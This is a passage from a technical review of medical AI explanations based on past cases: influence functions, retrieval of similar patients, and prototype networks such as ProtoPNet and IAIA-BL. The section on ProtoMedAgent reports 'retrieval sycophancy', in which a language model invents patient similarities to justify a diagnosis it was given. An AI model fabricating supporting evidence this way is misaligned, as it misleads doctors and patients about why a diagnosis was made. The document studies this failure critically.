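where *D* measures how far the outputs on the training cases have moved, θ₀ is the set of weights before the change, and λ is the amount of damping. The middle term rewards a higher loss on *z*, which undoes some of the training on that case. The other two penalise any change in the network's outputs or weights. In short, the PBRF makes the existing network partly unlearn one case while leaving everything else as it was.

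They removed random training images of handwritten digits, 20 for each network, and compared the influence estimates with three kinds of actual change:

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
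| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals, many of the numbers in the first two columns could be due to chance, but the PBRF column is clearly different. The estimates were accurate for the PBRF, which isn't what most people who used them wanted to know. Later work has largely accepted this. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a response to how poorly the original method performed, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it instead of ordinary retraining to judge estimates for groups of cases.

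The difference matters for the caption on a radiologist's screen. "Without this patient, the network would have given a lower score" is a claim about retraining, which the influence function doesn't support for a deep network. A supportable caption would be closer to "making this network unlearn this patient would lower the score". Bae and colleagues argue that estimating the effect of unlearning is good enough for finding mislabelled cases, and they are probably right, since a developer can check a suspicious label without knowing what a retrained network would do.

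An influential case may also make a strange explanation. In tests by Hanawa and colleagues, the training case with the highest influence belonged to the model's predicted class only 37% of the time, compared with 88% for the case closest by last-layer Euclidean distance. The influence function passed their test for dependence on the trained model, so its odd choices can't be dismissed as unrelated to the model. Many of these choices are probably outliers, because a case with a high loss has a long gradient and can score highly for many different patients. Using cosine similarity between gradients, which ignores their length, raised the match with the predicted class to 99.6%.

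Hanawa and colleagues conclude that metrics like the plain influence function are unsuitable for similarity-based explanation. That seems right for a display captioned "similar patients", but it doesn't show that the influence estimates are wrong. A benign mass can affect a malignant score, and a radiologist shown that mass would need to be told why it was included.

### Influential cases in medical imaging

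*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) applied influence estimates to CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The model answered questions about each image, such as whether it showed edema (fluid in the lungs). For one edema prediction, the most influential training example was paired with a question about consolidation, in which something other than air fills part of the lung. But the written report for that example described congested lung vessels, which are closely related to edema. A search limited to training examples labelled for edema would have missed this example.

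The paper concludes that such cases are more than arbitrary near neighbours. But a medically sensible connection is weak evidence of influence, because a good similarity search could also find an X-ray with congested vessels. Similarly, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) found that the most helpful training images for a handwritten digit had similar shapes. Testing whether these images changed the output requires intervening on the model, for example with the PBRF.

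Like a similar case, even a correct influence score doesn't identify which feature of the old X-ray mattered. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) links a prediction to particular regions of the training images, which could expose a shortcut such as the lead letter.

*Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) lists finding mislabelled data as one use of influence functions. It warns that the computation becomes prohibitive for large datasets and cites work that found the method unsuitable for explaining neural networks of any architecture. That finding seems too broad given Bae and colleagues' results.

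### Past patients as part of the input

A past patient can also affect the output without the model being trained on their record. Some systems retrieve the records of similar patients when a new patient arrives and give them to the model along with the new patient's record. The counterfactual is then much easier to test, because a developer can remove or replace a retrieved record, run the same model again and see whether the answer changes.

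*MED-COPILOT* (Chen, Patil and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model, a network that produces text in response to text. Its library holds 36,000 patient records, half from real intensive-care admissions and half from a program that simulates patients. The search combines keyword matching, on terms such as diagnoses and treatments, with the similarity of text embeddings. The system then puts the new case and the retrieved records into a prompt, and the language model uses them to answer. The system can also retrieve passages from clinical guidelines, and the user can switch off either the patient records or the guidelines.

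Chen and colleagues measured what each source added, using GPT-4.1-mini as the language model:

| Material supplied | MedQA | Clinical part of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| With similar patients | 85.1% | 91.4% |
| With guidelines | 87.0% | 95.2% |
| With both | 91.2% | 97.1% |

Adding similar patients alone raised accuracy by half a percentage point on MedQA and by 4.6 points on MMLU, both sets of exam-style questions. These figures don't show how often adding the patients changed an answer. On 1,000 questions, a gain of half a point could come from correcting five answers and spoiling none, or from correcting 52 and spoiling 47. The figures also don't show which of the retrieved patients mattered, because the comparison removed all of them at once.

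The interface highlights words in the retrieved records in yellow or red according to their similarity to the question. Chen and colleagues sensibly warn that users should not read the colours as causal importance, but using red to mean "highly important" encourages that reading.

EviScreen uses retrieved cases in an image network with no language model. In *Evidential Reasoning Advances Interpretable Real-World Disease Screening*, Lian, Zhou and Qin (2026) divided past scans into small patches and stored their embeddings in two libraries, one from healthy patients and one from patients with disease. The system compares each patch of a new scan with both libraries and retrieves the nearest patches. It then averages the retrieved embeddings, giving more weight to more similar patches, and computes the diagnosis from these averages. In the published formula, the new scan affects this step only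 by determining which patches are retrieved and how much weight each one gets, so past cases contribute directly to the prediction.

Retrieving past cases helped more on some datasets than on others. On one set of retinal photographs, retrieval raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.913. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of the diseased eyes, the system correctly cleared 73% of the healthy ones with retrieval and 62% without. On another retinal dataset, the AUROC barely differed, at 0.981 with retrieval and 0.978 without.

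These comparisons evaluate the system as a whole, while a doctor looks at particular patches. Lian and colleagues illustrate a prediction with three healthy and three diseased patches retrieved for one representative part of the scan, but every other part also retrieved its own patches. Removing one displayed patch might change very little, especially if the patch that replaces it is almost the same. To find out, a developer would have to remove it and rerun the system on the same scan.

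### When the written comparison is wrong

A language model can also describe a retrieved case inaccurately. *ProtoMedAgent* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and colleagues, 2026) calls one form of this "retrieval sycophancy", in which the model invents similarities between the new patient and the retrieved ones to make a diagnosis it has been given seem justified.

One study of bone density reports used spine scans and clinical records from 4,160 patients. A prototype network classified each patient as having normal bone, osteopenia (low bone density) or osteoporosis, and retrieved past cases. A separate language model then wrote a report comparing the patient with those cases. The language model could not change the diagnosis, because the prototype network had already made it.

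To check the reports, a program listed the findings that the new patient and each retrieved case shared, and those on which they differed. When a language model wrote the comparison from the retrieved material without further controls, only 46.2% of the similarities and differences in its reports were on these lists. The figure was 63.1% for a model adapted to the task and 91.2% for ProtoMedAgent, which gives the language model the lists to write from, then checks the draft against them and returns it for correction.

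Part of this advantage comes from the design of the test, since ProtoMedAgent wrote from the same kind of list that the test used for scoring. The lists also depend on another model's description of the scans, so a finding that this model missed or wrongly reported would go unnoticed. Still, the 46.2% is alarming. A doctor reading such a report would have to check every comparison against the old scan, so the report would save her little work.

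ProtoMedAgent also has a privacy rule that hides cases from the language model if they have rare combinations of features. At the chosen setting, it hid 22 of 54 cases. The hidden cases still contribute to the prototype network's diagnosis, so a report can describe every case it mentions accurately and still leave out one that helped produce the diagnosis.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues write that small changes in the retrieved cases led to controlled changes in the report, but they give no measurement of this in the main text. A convincing test would change one retrieved patient at a time and keep the rest of the input the same. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the developer would first have to run the unchanged prompt several times to see how often the answer varies. The developer could then replace a retrieved patient with a random one, or keep the retrieved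 patient's findings and reverse only the diagnosis.

Changing the feature a system cites from a past patient reveals more than changing that patient's diagnosis. Suppose a system calls a new mass malignant and cites a past patient whose mass had the same spiky outline. If reversing the past patient's diagnosis also reverses the system's answer, that patient affected the answer. But the system may have copied the diagnosis without using the outline. To check, the developer would restore the diagnosis, change the past patient's outline from spiky to smooth, and run the system again.

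## Networks that classify by comparison with stored prototypes

A prototype network selects its comparison cases during training, often only a few per diagnosis, and scores every new scan against the same ones, whereas EviScreen retrieves a different set of past cases for each new patient. Most medical versions follow ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced for identifying birds and cars. Each ProtoPNet prototype represents part of a training image, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The explanation pairs that part with the area of the new photograph that matched it best.

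### How ProtoPNet scores an image

ProtoPNet is built from an ordinary image network with the final layers removed. The remaining layers turn an image into a grid of embeddings, called the feature map, in which each embedding represents one patch of the image. For a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid is 7 by 7 and each embedding is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.

A prototype is another list of the same length. For each prototype, the program

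1. computes the squared Euclidean distance *d*² between the prototype and each of the 49 patches;
2. turns each distance into a similarity, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero;
3. keeps the highest of the 49 similarities and drops the rest;
4. multiplies it by one weight for each class and adds the result to that class's score.

A patch far from the prototype has a similarity close to 0. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match has a similarity of 9.2.

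Suppose a mammogram version has only two prototypes, a spiky piece of outline from a past cancer and a smooth piece from a past benign mass. In a new mass, the patch closest to the malignant prototype has *d*² = 0.5, and the patch closest to the benign one has *d*² = 2. Ignoring ε, the similarities are log(1.5/0.5) = 1.10 and log(3/2) = 0.41. Chen and colleagues start training with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. With those weights,

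malignant score = 1 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.90

benign score = 1 × 0.41 − 0.5 × 1.10 = −0.14

The last step, called softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives a probability of malignancy of 0.74.

These stored cases are part of the calculation, unlike the three masses displayed beside the 0.91. Deleting the benign prototype would change the scores to 1.10 and −0.55, raising the probability to 0.84.

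With more prototypes, the sums get longer but work the same way. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues show a similarity of 6.5 between the bird's head and a stored woodpecker head, and 4.4 between its wing and a stored wing. Both count towards the woodpecker score, along with the similarities to the other prototypes for that species. Each species has ten prototypes, so the network for 200 species has 2,000.

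### Training the prototypes and tying them to real images

Training has three stages, which developers can repeat. In the first, the program adjusts the image network and the prototypes together and leaves the class weights at 1 and −0.5. It minimises

average classification loss + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two extra terms count.

The cluster term, Clst, is the average, over all training images, of the smallest *d*² between any patch of the image and any prototype of its class. The separation term, Sep, is the negative of the same average computed with the prototypes of other classes. If the invented mass were a malignant training case, it would contribute 0.5 to Clst and −2 to Sep. The program can lower the loss by moving one patch closer to a malignant prototype or moving the patches nearest to the benign prototypes away from them.

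These terms discourage some useless prototypes. For example, the separation term would penalise a malignant prototype that showed ordinary breast tissue, because benign films contain matching patches. But the terms do not discourage shortcuts. If a lead letter appears on every film from the cancer clinic and on no others, a prototype of the letter fully satisfies both terms.

After the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that need not match anything in a real image. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. The program can then draw the prototype by computing the similarity map for that training image, enlarging the map to the size of the image and cropping the image to the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values.

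Projection changes the model as well as the picture. If it moved the malignant prototype so that the new mass was at *d*² = 0.8 instead of 0.5, the similarity would fall to 0.81 and the probability of malignancy to 0.65. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct after projection if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class is far enough ahead. The required lead is at least 13.9 points with ten prototypes per class and at least 1.39 with one, and the invented mass falls short of even the smaller figure. The theorem therefore gives some reassurance about clear cases but none about the doubtful ones, which a radiologist would want explained.

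In the third stage, the program adjusts only the class weights. A penalty pushes the weights between prototypes and classes other than their own towards 0, because Chen and colleagues wanted to limit arguments of the form "this is a sparrow because it is not a woodpecker". If the −0.5 weights in the example went to 0 and the others stayed at 1, the scores would be 1.10 and 0.41 and the probability would be 0.67.

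*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, lists three reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on which features helped the network classify the training data.

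### IAIA-BL: prototypes for the outline of a breast mass

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) report in *IAIA-BL* that an unmodified ProtoPNet applied to mammograms had high validation accuracy but based its predictions on regions without relevant medical information. Their replacement changes what the prototypes represent, where they may match and how the program adds up the matches.

IAIA-BL first classifies the margin of the mass, meaning its outline, as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated. The final model has four circumscribed prototypes, three indistinct and four spiculated. A second layer computes the probability of malignancy from the three margin scores alone. The developers trained this layer last, so that the biopsy results could not influence the prototypes. With *c*, *i* and *s* for the circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated scores, the published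 formula is

probability of malignancy = σ((−16*c* − 10*i* + 6*s* − 155)/100)

where σ is the same function as in the earlier score formula. For invented scores of *c* = −10, *i* = −5 and *s* = 20, the three products are 160, 50 and 120, and the probability is 0.85. Anyone can check this by hand, which is a real advantage over a network with millions of weights. But the largest contribution in this example comes from the low circumscribed score. The model would be calling the mass malignant more because it lacks a smooth outline than because it has a spiky one, and a display of matching spiky prototypes wouldn't make that obvious. IAIA-BL starts its weights between prototypes and other margin types at −1, and its published objective for that layer has no penalty to push them towards 0, so negative margin scores can occur.

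A radiologist marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 training images to keep the prototypes from relying on shortcuts. Training then penalised a prototype for matching anything outside the marks on an image of its own type, or anything on an image of another type. Thirty marked images were enough to make a difference, which matters because marking takes a lot of expert time.

The remaining change is that IAIA-BL averages the nine highest patch similarities, the top 5% of its 14 by 14 grid. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest, so a mass with one spiky patch can get the same similarity as a mass with spikes all round. If nine patches each have a similarity of 4, the maximum and the average are both 4. If one patch has 4 and the next eight have 0.4, the maximum is still 4 but the average is 0.8.

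To measure the effect, Barnett and colleagues took the pixels that matched each prototype most strongly and computed how many lay within the mass and how many lay on the part of its margin that a radiologist had marked. For IAIA-BL, 94% lay within the mass and 41% on the marked margin, compared with 51% and 24% for the original ProtoPNet. IAIA-BL is a clear improvement on ProtoPNet, which matched healthy tissue about half the time, but more than half of its strongest matches were still outside the marked features.

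The data came from 1,136 masses in 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. Barnett and colleagues left out 579 masses with obscured margins, because such margins usually require more imaging and are not very informative about malignancy, and 41 with microlobulated margins, because there were so few. Those two groups make up 55% of the masses, and the model has no prototype for either. It would still score such a margin as some mixture of the three types for which it has prototypes.

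### Whole recordings as prototypes: ProtoPMed-EEG and ProtoEEG-kNN

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) built ProtoPMed-EEG, a prototype network for patients in intensive care. It sorts recordings into seizures, four kinds of rhythmic or periodic activity that can also harm the brain, and "other". The data are 50,697 recordings of 50 seconds each from 2,711 patients. Each recording's correct label is the one most of its expert raters chose. On average, pairs of raters agreed only 52% of the time.

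Here each prototype is a whole recording rather than part of one. The network turns each 10-second stretch into 255 numbers and joins five stretches into an embedding of 1,275 numbers. It then multiplies the cosine similarity between two embeddings by 64, so embeddings that point in the same direction score 64 and perpendicular ones score 0. Only recordings with at least 20 expert votes could become prototypes, which makes a prototype less likely to have a doubtful label.

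The model has five prototypes for each of the six classes and one for each of the 15 pairs of classes. These dual-class prototypes are new in this model. A prototype for the pair "seizure" and "generalised periodic discharges", for instance, starts with a weight of 1 for both classes and −1 for the other four. A recording that resembles this prototype gets a higher score for both classes.

Allowing a prototype to belong to more than one class suits this problem better than ProtoPNet's strict assignment of each prototype to one class. Bird species are distinct, but neurologists have long suspected that these EEG patterns shade into one another. Barnett and colleagues also tried a training term that forces wide gaps between classes, and the results got much worse. They suspect that the term penalized the network for placing intermediate recordings between classes.

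They claim that such explanations match the model's calculations perfectly, but acknowledge that only the final steps are interpretable. A clinician who sees two similar recordings still has to guess whether the height of the waves, their spacing or something else made the embeddings similar.

Forty-five prototypes may also be too few to provide a convincing match for every patient. Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, encountered this problem with interictal epileptiform discharges, brief abnormal waves between seizures that help doctors diagnose epilepsy. The waves vary greatly in shape and location. To build ProtoEEG-kNN, they first train a network with prototypes to get good embeddings, then replace the prototypes with all 12,411 training recordings. For a new recording, the model finds the ten most similar ones and averages their labels.

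The labels are fractions because eight specialists judged each one-second recording and disagreed about 81% of the time. If the specialists' votes for the ten neighbours average 0.65, the output is 0.65. The final model is therefore a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a network's embeddings.

The similarity measure also follows clinical practice more closely. It compares each of the 37 channels separately by embedding, range, variance and frequency content, then gives more weight to the channels that matter most. The program finds these channels by blanking out all the others and rerunning a classifier.

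Four neurologists and one trainee specialist judged the matches without knowing where they came from. For each of 100 recordings, they ranked the best match from each of three models (ProtoEEG-kNN, the version with prototypes, and an older nearest-neighbour network) and a randomly chosen recording with the same label. They ranked ProtoEEG-kNN's match first 47% of the time, the older network's 37%, the random recording 10%, and the prototype 5%.

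A random recording with the right diagnosis resembled the patient's recording more than the prototype did, even though the prototype version classified 80% of the test recordings correctly. The experts saw only clear examples of the abnormal waves, and for those a random example of the same diagnosis is probably a fairly good match. The result is still a problem for networks with few prototypes, because a prototype can work well as a reference point in the embedding space without looking much like the patient's recording.

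### Named findings, unlabelled heart recordings and blood tests

Concept-based similarity reasoning (CSR), presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2025, assigns prototypes to concepts, which on a chest X-ray are named findings such as a pleural effusion. *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes the design. Each concept has several prototypes. The network computes the cosine similarity between each prototype and every image patch, keeps the highest score for each prototype, and combines these scores in a weighted sum for each diagnosis. In principle, this gives a doctor an extra step to check, because the network links patches to findings and then findings to a diagnosis.

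CSR also lets a doctor draw a box on the X-ray to direct the model to a region. Khanbayov and colleagues point out that if the doctor draws the box to support one finding but the similarities inside it favour another, CSR applies the box anyway and may strengthen a mistake. Their own system first compares the average similarities inside the box and warns of a mismatch. In simulations with wrong labels, it caught 85% of the errors at a favourable setting, but considerably fewer when they limited false alarms to a rate that clinics might accept.

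All the networks described so far need labelled data to find their prototypes. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) separates finding prototypes from learning diagnoses for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A network first learns 1,000 prototypes from a large collection of ECGs without using any diagnoses. It is trained to produce similar lists of prototype similarity scores for two ECGs from the same patient, and different lists for ECGs from different patients. This training will pick up any pattern that stays stable in one person, whether or not it indicates a disease.

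The second step finds out which patterns are useful for a particular set of diagnoses. For each prototype and each diagnosis, a program computes

*Q* = (average similarity with the diagnosis − average similarity without it)/*s*

where *s* is the typical spread of the similarities within the two groups. If ECGs with a certain heart block have an average similarity of 0.6 to a prototype, other ECGs have 0.2, and the spread is 0.2, then *Q* is 2. The program distributes the prototypes so that every diagnosis gets 14, none is used twice, and the total of the *Q* values is as high as possible. Projection then ties each prototype to a real ECG with its diagnosis, and a simple regression learns the weights.

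This works with little labelled data. On two of six datasets, the adapted network did as well with 4,000 labelled ECGs as a similar network that learned its prototypes from labelled data did with more than 64,000. But assigning a fixed number of prototypes to each diagnosis can cause problems when there are many diagnoses. One dataset has 71, and assigning 14 prototypes to each uses 994 of the 1,000 available. Nearly every prototype is therefore assigned to a diagnosis, however weak the connection, and after projection a weakly connected prototype looks as credible as a strongly connected one.

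Many diagnoses depend on tables of blood tests and symptoms, which have no image patches. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) presents MEDIC, a network that uses small groups of measurements as the equivalent. MEDIC divides each measurement into three ranges, and learns both the limits of those ranges and which measurements to group together. A prototype is a combination of conditions from a real patient's record, such as "bilirubin between 0.79 and 3.43, no enlarged liver, no spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin". The network embeds each group of the new patient's measurements, finds the group closest to each prototype, and computes the prediction from these distances.

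Some of the learned limits make medical sense. In data on cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, MEDIC put the lowest limit for albumin at 3.7 grams per decilitre, close to the clinical reference value of 3.5. The lowest limit for copper was −8.98. Copper levels can't be negative, so the model effectively uses two ranges for copper.

The example that Karolczak and Stefanowski chose to illustrate the reasoning is less reassuring. The patient has an enlarged liver, and MEDIC predicts death. All five of the closest prototypes include the condition "no enlarged liver". The second closest, with a similarity of 0.846, has four conditions:

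| Condition in the prototype | The patient | Match |
|---|---|---|
| No enlarged liver | Enlarged liver | No |
| No spider-shaped vessels | None | Yes |
| Cholesterol at least 667 | 370 | No |
| Copper at least 103.76 | 42 | No |

Karolczak and Stefanowski nevertheless list the absence of an enlarged liver among the clinically relevant signals that contributed to the prediction. The mismatch probably arises because MEDIC measures distance between embeddings, and two groups of measurements can have similar embeddings without sharing the conditions written beside them. Because its conditions are readable, this prototype is easier to inspect than a patch of an X-ray, and a reader can see that it doesn't describe the patient.

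### What accuracy the comparison costs

Published results mostly show that forcing a network to decide by comparison reduces its accuracy slightly or not at all. Accuracy could fall because the network can use only what its prototypes capture. Higher is better for every measure in the table.

| Prototype network | Task | Measure | Prototype network's result | Comparison model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
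| ProtoPNet on VGG-19 | Bird species | Accuracy | 78.0% | 75.1% (VGG-19) |
| ProtoPNet on ResNet-152 | Bird species | Accuracy | 78.0% | 81.5% (ResNet-152) |
| IAIA-BL | Mass margin | AUROC | 0.951 | 0.947 (VGG-16) |
| IAIA-BL | Malignancy | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.87 (VGG-16) |
| ProtoPMed-EEG | EEG pattern | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.89 (SPaRCNet) |
| ProtoEEG-kNN | Epileptiform discharges | AUROC | 0.876 | 0.844 (SpikeNet) |
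| CSR, rebuilt by others | Tuberculosis | Macro-F1 | 0.706 | 0.993 (ResNet-50) |
| MEDIC | Cirrhosis outcome | G-mean | 0.689 | 0.684 (XGBoost) |
| MEDIC | Diabetes | G-mean | 0.737 | 0.745 (XGBoost) |

For birds, the effect of prototypes on accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.9, depending on the underlying image network. Chen and colleagues reached 84.8% accuracy by adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets, but a reader would then have to consider 30 prototypes for each species.

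IAIA-BL matched the unconstrained VGG-16 network at classifying mass margins, even though IAIA-BL's developers chose the version of VGG-16 that did best on the test images. At predicting malignancy, IAIA-BL scored 0.03 lower. The test covered only 75 masses, and the 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL runs from 0.74 to 0.94, so the true gap could be zero or several times larger than 0.03. Radiologists scored 0.91; they had more information than the model but used ordinary monitors.

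A model that can use only three margin scores can be expected to lose some useful information. Barnett and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 might estimate a patient's age from the density of her breast tissue. Age helps predict cancer, but the radiologist already knows it, so leaving it out of the score would do little harm. They also note that doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 2%, so a mass scored at 5% leads to the same procedure as one scored at 95%.

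ProtoPMed-EEG's improvement over SPaRCNet, a black-box network that classifies the same six patterns, may not come from its prototypes. ProtoPMed-EEG started from SPaRCNet's trained weights and uses 50 seconds of each recording, whereas SPaRCNet uses 10. The longer input could account for the whole improvement.

Barnett and colleagues call the difference statistically significant. When they drew random samples of recordings from the test set, ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher AUROC in every sample. But the 35,740 test recordings came from only 761 patients, and recordings from the same patient are not independent. When they sampled patients instead, ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher AUROC in 77% of samples, well short of the usual standard for significance. These results suggest that using prototypes did not measurably reduce performance.

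The AUROC of ProtoPMed-EEG fell by 0.06 to 0.85 on 1,500 recordings from another hospital. This fall is not alarming, given that the mix of patterns there was very different (60% were in the "other" class, compared with 22% before) and that ten experts supplied the labels instead of 124.

ProtoEEG-kNN also started from the network it outperformed. Removing both of its clinical comparison features, the added signal measures and the channel weights, raised the AUROC from 0.876 to 0.885, so those features did not produce the gain. Tang and colleagues keep them because the matches look closer with them. If the matches do look closer, a hospital would lose 0.009 of AUROC in exchange for better-looking explanations, which seems reasonable.

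CSR has the only large loss in the table. Macro-F1 combines the share of each class's cases that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct, then averages the result over the classes. Khanbayov and colleagues built their own version of CSR, which scored between 0.728 and 0.798 in their other test set-ups, still far below ResNet-50.

Comparison with prototypes is probably not the main cause of CSR's weaker result. The task was to separate healthy people, people with active tuberculosis and people who were sick with something else, but the only concepts were types of tuberculosis. CSR had no prototype for any other disease, so it had to tell healthy people from the otherwise sick by how little they resembled tuberculosis patients. CSR also kept its image network fixed while learning the final weights. When Khanbayov and colleagues trained all parts of their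 own prototype system together, with a more flexible final layer, the system reached 0.990. Its strongest match for a finding fell inside the marked lesion only 9% of the time, about as rarely as CSR's (8%).

MEDIC's results are close to those of XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The g-mean is the square root of sensitivity times specificity, so a model can't score well by ignoring the rarer outcome. The cirrhosis data cover 312 patients, with 19 in the smallest class, so a lead of half a percentage point could easily disappear if a few patients were different. On a third dataset, for kidney disease, MEDIC and two of the standard methods all scored a perfect 1, so that test can't show whether MEDIC's approach reduces performance.

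ProtoSSL is compared mainly with other prototype networks. After further training on labelled ECGs, it had a higher AUROC on all six datasets than a prototype network trained from scratch. On the dataset with 71 diagnoses, for example, it scored 0.911 against 0.900. Without that further training it scored only 0.881 there, although medical students preferred its prototypes. Song and colleagues put the comparison with black-box networks in a supplement, so the main results don't measure what a hospital would lose by choosing a prototype network over a black-box one.

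## Whether a prototype shows why the model gave its output

Prototype networks lose little or no accuracy, but that is a reason to use them only if they also benefit doctors. Supporters say the benefit is faithful explanations. Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's developers, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. Barnett and colleagues claim that ProtoPMed-EEG's explanations match its calculations perfectly. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, call prototype networks' explanations more faithful by design than post hoc ones.

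The argument for this has four premises:

1. The network computes its output from the similarity scores.
2. The case on the screen is the one the network compared the scan with.
3. The highlighted region is where the similarity score came from.
4. The resemblance a viewer sees is the resemblance the score measures.

If all four are true, the display shows a radiologist why the model gave its output. ProtoPNet's design guarantees the first two. The other two depend on what the network learned, and the evidence for them is much weaker.

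### Does the output come from the similarity scores?

In ProtoPNet it does, because the class scores are weighted sums of the similarities and nothing else.

PIP-Net, a later network by Nauta and colleagues, makes the sum easier to read. As *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes it, the prototypes compete at each position in the image, and the network keeps each prototype's strongest match. With *s*ₖ for the strongest match of prototype *k*,

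score for a class = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

where no weight may be negative. A prototype can therefore only add evidence for a class. IAIA-BL can call a mass malignant mainly because it lacks a smooth outline, but PIP-Net can't reason that way.

A display of the closest prototypes can leave out what determined the model's output. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) tested an earlier network that recognised handwritten digits by their distances to 15 prototypes. They altered test images so that the distances changed but the network's answers did not. One image of a 2 was originally 0.23 and 0.34 away from the two prototypes of a 2, and more than 1 away from all the others. After the alteration, the three nearest prototypes were a 0, a 1 and a 9, but the network still classified the image as a 2.

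The network computed its answer from a weighted sum of all 15 distances, so the first premise was true. But someone who saw only the three nearest prototypes would not have known why the answer was 2.

Zheng and colleagues trace the problem to the first stage of the network, which turns the image into an embedding. PIP-Net has 768 prototypes when developers build it on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a common image network. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports about 28 million adjustable values for the whole model. With two diagnoses, at most 1,536 of those values, or about one in 18,000, connect prototypes to diagnoses. The rest, nearly all of them in the first stage, determine what counts as similar, and they are as hard to interpret as the weights of any other network.

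A defender of prototype networks can reply that radiologists can't explain how they recognise a spiky outline either. They can say that they saw one and that it made them suspect cancer, and a prototype network offers the same kind of account. This reply seems fair, provided that the feature the network matches really is a spiky outline.

### Is the case on the screen the one the network used?

ProtoPNet shows the user the training patches it compared the new scan with, because projection ties each prototype to a real training patch. PIP-Net has no projection step and stores no patches. Its developers illustrate each prototype afterwards with the patches that activate it most strongly. These pictures are examples of what the prototype responds to, but the network did not compare the new scan with any of them.

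Baniecki and Biecek examined how much projection guarantees. They altered a trained ProtoViT, a prototype network that identifies 200 species of birds, so that its prototypes were patches of birds from species outside the 200 in one version and patches of cars in another.

| Underlying network | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
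| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The best of the altered models identified birds with 85.7% accuracy by comparing them with cars. In one explanation, the most important match was between a bird's eye and a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

The altered network really does compare the bird with the headlight, and the screen truthfully shows the headlight, so the experiment doesn't refute the premise. It does show that a truthful comparison can be uninformative, and that high accuracy is poor evidence that the prototypes mean anything.

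Defenders can point out that the experiment needed full access to the model and that an ordinary developer would project the prototypes onto medical images from the right class. Anyone who saw a car would also know something was wrong. But most people wouldn't notice a bird of the wrong species, and a small grey patch from the wrong kind of X-ray could be just as hard to spot.

### Does the highlighted region contain what raised the score?

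ProtoPNet finds the region by enlarging its 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the image. This treats each embedding as a description of the square beneath it, which is 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. But the layers of an image network repeatedly combine each position with its neighbours, so an embedding can depend on a much larger area. In VGG-19, one of the networks Chen and colleagues used to build ProtoPNet, that area can be 268 pixels wide, enough to cover the whole image for a position near the centre. Pixels close to the position usually have the most effect, but the box doesn't show whether a distant one mattered.

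Sacha and colleagues (2024) call this weakness spatial misalignment and measured it with specially altered images. Xu-Darme and colleagues (2023) tested how ProtoPNet and a related network, ProtoTree, draw their patches. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025), Xu-Darme's group criticised the method and proposed other ways to find the relevant pixels.

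Gautam and colleagues developed one such alternative, prototypical relevance propagation. It works back from the similarity score through the network, dividing the score among each layer's inputs until it reaches the pixels. If a marker in the corner had raised the similarity score of a patch of lung, this method could colour the marker, while the enlarged map would colour only the lung. Schlinge and colleagues use it to draw the prototypes in their evaluation. But a score can be divided among pixels in more than one way, so this picture needs testing too. It is also a post hoc explanation, which prototype networks were meant to make unnecessary.

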